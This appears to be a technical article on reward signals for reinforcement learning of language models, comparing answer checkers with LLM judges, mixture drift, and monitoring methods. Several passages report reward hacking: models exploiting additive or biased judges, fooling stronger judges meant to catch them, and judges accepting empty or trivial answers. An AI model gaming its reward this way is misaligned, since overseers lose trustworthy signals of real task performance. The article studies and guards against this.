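Suppose the answer key is (−∞, −5), two of eight rollouts answer k < −5, and the other six are wrong. If the matcher rejects all eight, the model learns nothing from them. If TinyV then accepts the two right answers, each gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Such groups were common early in training. The matcher found no right answer for 50% of the questions, while the larger language models found none for 35%.

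| Model | Reward | HardVerify-Math | Average of three other tests | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher | 58.64 | 49.54 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher and TinyV | 68.68 | 49.72 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher | 62.65 | 55.34 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher and TinyV | 69.08 | 56.94 | 59.97 |

TinyV raised the overall averages by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step take about 6% longer. But most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to match. On the other three tests, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues also trained on questions for which the matcher had rejected correct answers.

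Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper does not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. This matters because TinyV can only add rewards. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers independently, at least one would pass in 34% of groups of eight wrong answers, and the update would then reinforce only wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' model learned to exploit a fine-tuned judge that could also only add rewards.

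A more accurate judge may also add little. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge called xVerify that classified answers far more accurately than a standard matcher but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Another design uses the judge only when every sampled answer fails the checker. Suppose all eight answers fail, but the judge gives one 0.6 for its steps and the others 0.1. Training then reinforces the answer that scored 0.6. Gupta and Joshi report that this design avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of judge supplied the whole reward.

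### A mixture that drifted from its plan

Developers can also give the checker and the judge separate prompts. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) tried this at the Indian company Gnani.AI with a model that has about 32 billion parameters and handles English and eight Indian languages.

The version the researchers released was trained only on tasks with checkable answers. It improved at mathematics and science, but on a reading test in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The reward did not require an answer in the user's language, and English answers received higher rewards on average during training. In a separate run, the researchers added a language reward and made other changes, and the reading score rose above its starting level.

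They then continued that run with a judge, to cover open-ended requests. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with the next one in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge had to prefer one answer in each pair, so the whole group could not tie. The score on one programming test rose by 13.2 points. But scores for copying short answers out of a passage fell by 24 to 38 points, mainly because the model had started putting the answers in full sentences.

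The judge did not see the model's reasoning, so the length of the reasoning drifted. The researchers tried to control it with a bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group. Average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. The bonus had no lower limit, so among three equally good answers with 6,000, 3,000 and 0 characters of reasoning, the one with none would always receive it. A target length also failed. It shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The researchers settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, which would penalize none of those three answers.

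To limit the damage from judge-only training, Raj and colleagues retrained with 70% of the prompts scored by the judge and 30% by exact checkers. Their training method discards any group whose rewards are all equal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 answers get the same verdict is

$$z(p) = p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that the group ties |
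|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

The model almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the checkable problems. Training discarded 35–49% of the checker's groups but kept all of the judge's, so the planned 70:30 mixture of judge to checker groups became roughly 80:20. Replacing the discarded groups also made each step take 2.27 times as long as in the judge-only run, and the researchers stopped after 30 steps.

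The fall from 30% to 20% is not large and may not be the main reason the mixture failed. Raj and colleagues calculate that choosing problems of intermediate difficulty would have cut the discards by more than a factor of ten, but they did not test whether this would have prevented the failure. Instead, they trained the judge-trained model to imitate the token predictions of its earlier version, which recovered 81% of the lost performance without using any reward.

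### How published recipes divide the work

*Olmo 3* also gives checkers and judges separate prompts. Its reasoning models trained on this mixture:

| Prompts | Number | Scorer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | Answer matcher | 0 or 1 |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | A function for each constraint | 1 if all pass, otherwise 0 |
| Programming | 23,110 | Unit tests | Share passed, or 1 only if all pass (the developers tried both) |
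| General chat | 21,387 | Qwen3 32B as judge, with a reference answer for some prompts | 0 to 1 |

Its version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a scorer has more influence when its scores are more spread out. For example, a checker might pass half of one group, giving scores of 1 and 0, while a judge gives half of another group 0.8 and the rest 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages +1 and −1 in both groups. Without that division, they are ±0.5 in the checker's group and ±0.05 in the judge's, so the judge has a tenth of the checker's influence.

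When the developers trained only on checkable instructions, IFEval scores rose but scores fell on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general helpfulness. Training on the full mixture of prompts raised IFEval scores about as much and kept AlpacaEval 2 scores high. The developers credit the judge's reward for this, but the mixture also added ordinary chat requests and other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect.

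Results for the finished models were less consistent. During reinforcement learning, the AlpacaEval 2 score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 50.6 to 52.1. The score of the 32-billion-parameter model without long reasoning fell from 69.7 to 59.8, although its training also included judged chat prompts.

The developers chose the proportions largely by judgement. They tested individual datasets in short runs, favoured the promising ones, and used roughly equal amounts of data from each area. They say runs were too expensive to test the full range of options, and they reused the smaller model's mixture for the larger one.

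Other developers add judges only in a later part of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Mistral did with its Ministral reasoning models.

Two methods from 2026 combine the checker and the judge more closely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for information and write reports. A judge scores each report against a rubric, and smaller rewards cover its format, its citations and the agent's use of search tools. The developers gave the rubric the most weight because they consider it the main signal for well-supported content.

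*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact checks to train the judge. Several strong models apply a rubric to the same answer, and the median of their scores becomes the judge's target. If three of them give a criterion 0.5, 1 and 1, the target is 1. For criteria that depend on a particular value, the judge must extract the value, and a program checks it. This makes the judge easy to train automatically, but the checks measure agreement with other models, so the judge can learn mistakes that those models share.

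### What to measure before and during training

**Error rates on the model's own outputs.** A team can estimate these by having people recheck some of the accepted answers and some of the rejected ones. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. Rechecking 100 from each group reveals 2 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 30 right answers among the rejected ones. Scaled up to all 1,000, the estimates are:

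| | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 588 | 120 | 17% wrongly rejected |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 280 | 4% wrongly accepted |

The false-negative rate is 120 out of 708 right answers, or about 17%, while the 30% figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found is also a share of rejections, not the share of right answers that their matcher rejects. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because the model's outputs change.

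Random samples can miss rare exploits. Even if none of 300 sampled accepted answers is wrong, about 1% of all accepted answers could still be. A team should also test a judge with empty answers, single symbols and phrases that merely introduce a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted such inputs 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In one study, training a judge further on inputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without this training, but newly found exploits still worked on the improved judge 9–31% of the time.

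Counting how often a judge fails to finish is also useful. Raj and colleagues' judge scored 88.3 on a standard test of judges but 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some of its responses ended before the verdict.

A team can periodically score a sample of rollouts with a separate grader that has no effect on training. If the reward keeps rising while this score stalls, the model may be exploiting the reward. The check should continue throughout training because exploitation can start late. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The independent grader can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained with reasoning judges that wrote answers that fooled the stronger judge meant to catch them.

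Simple counts can show changes that are not visible in an average score. Raj and colleagues recommend tracking how often the model answers in the requested language, puts its answer in the required box, and calls tools. After training with a language reward, their model's score for making several tool calls at once fell from 69.5 to 0.5. The model could still make the missing calls, but it waited until the next turn to make them.

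**Altered tasks.** Changing a task's surface details can show whether the model learned what the checker was supposed to measure. Renaming the trains exposed copied labels in the logic puzzles, and changing the numbers in mathematics problems could serve as a similar test. When a judge gives the reward, a team can also reword the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained to please a judge of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, because that part of the gain had come from the wording.

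**Each source's share of the update.** The planned mixture of prompts can be a poor guide to what the model learns from. For each source k, let n be its share of the prompts, m the fraction of its groups with unequal scores, and a the typical size of its advantages. Its approximate share of the update is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{n_k m_k a_k}{\sum_j n_j m_j a_j}$$

Raj and colleagues use the first two factors. The third matters when training does not divide by the standard deviation. The table applies the formula to a 70:30 mixture in which 42% of the checker's groups tie, using the advantages from the *Olmo 3* example.

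| Measure | Judge | Checker | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned prompts | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Groups with unequal scores | 70 | 17.4 | 80% |
| Update, with the division | 70 | 17.4 | 80% |
| Update, without the division | 3.5 | 8.7 | 29% |

Either the judge or the checker can therefore dominate training on the same prompts. If training gives every token equal weight, as in *Olmo 3*, a source with longer answers also has more influence. A team needs to log these figures for every source. Raj and colleagues initially missed the shift in their mixture because they monitored only the judge's groups, which never tied.
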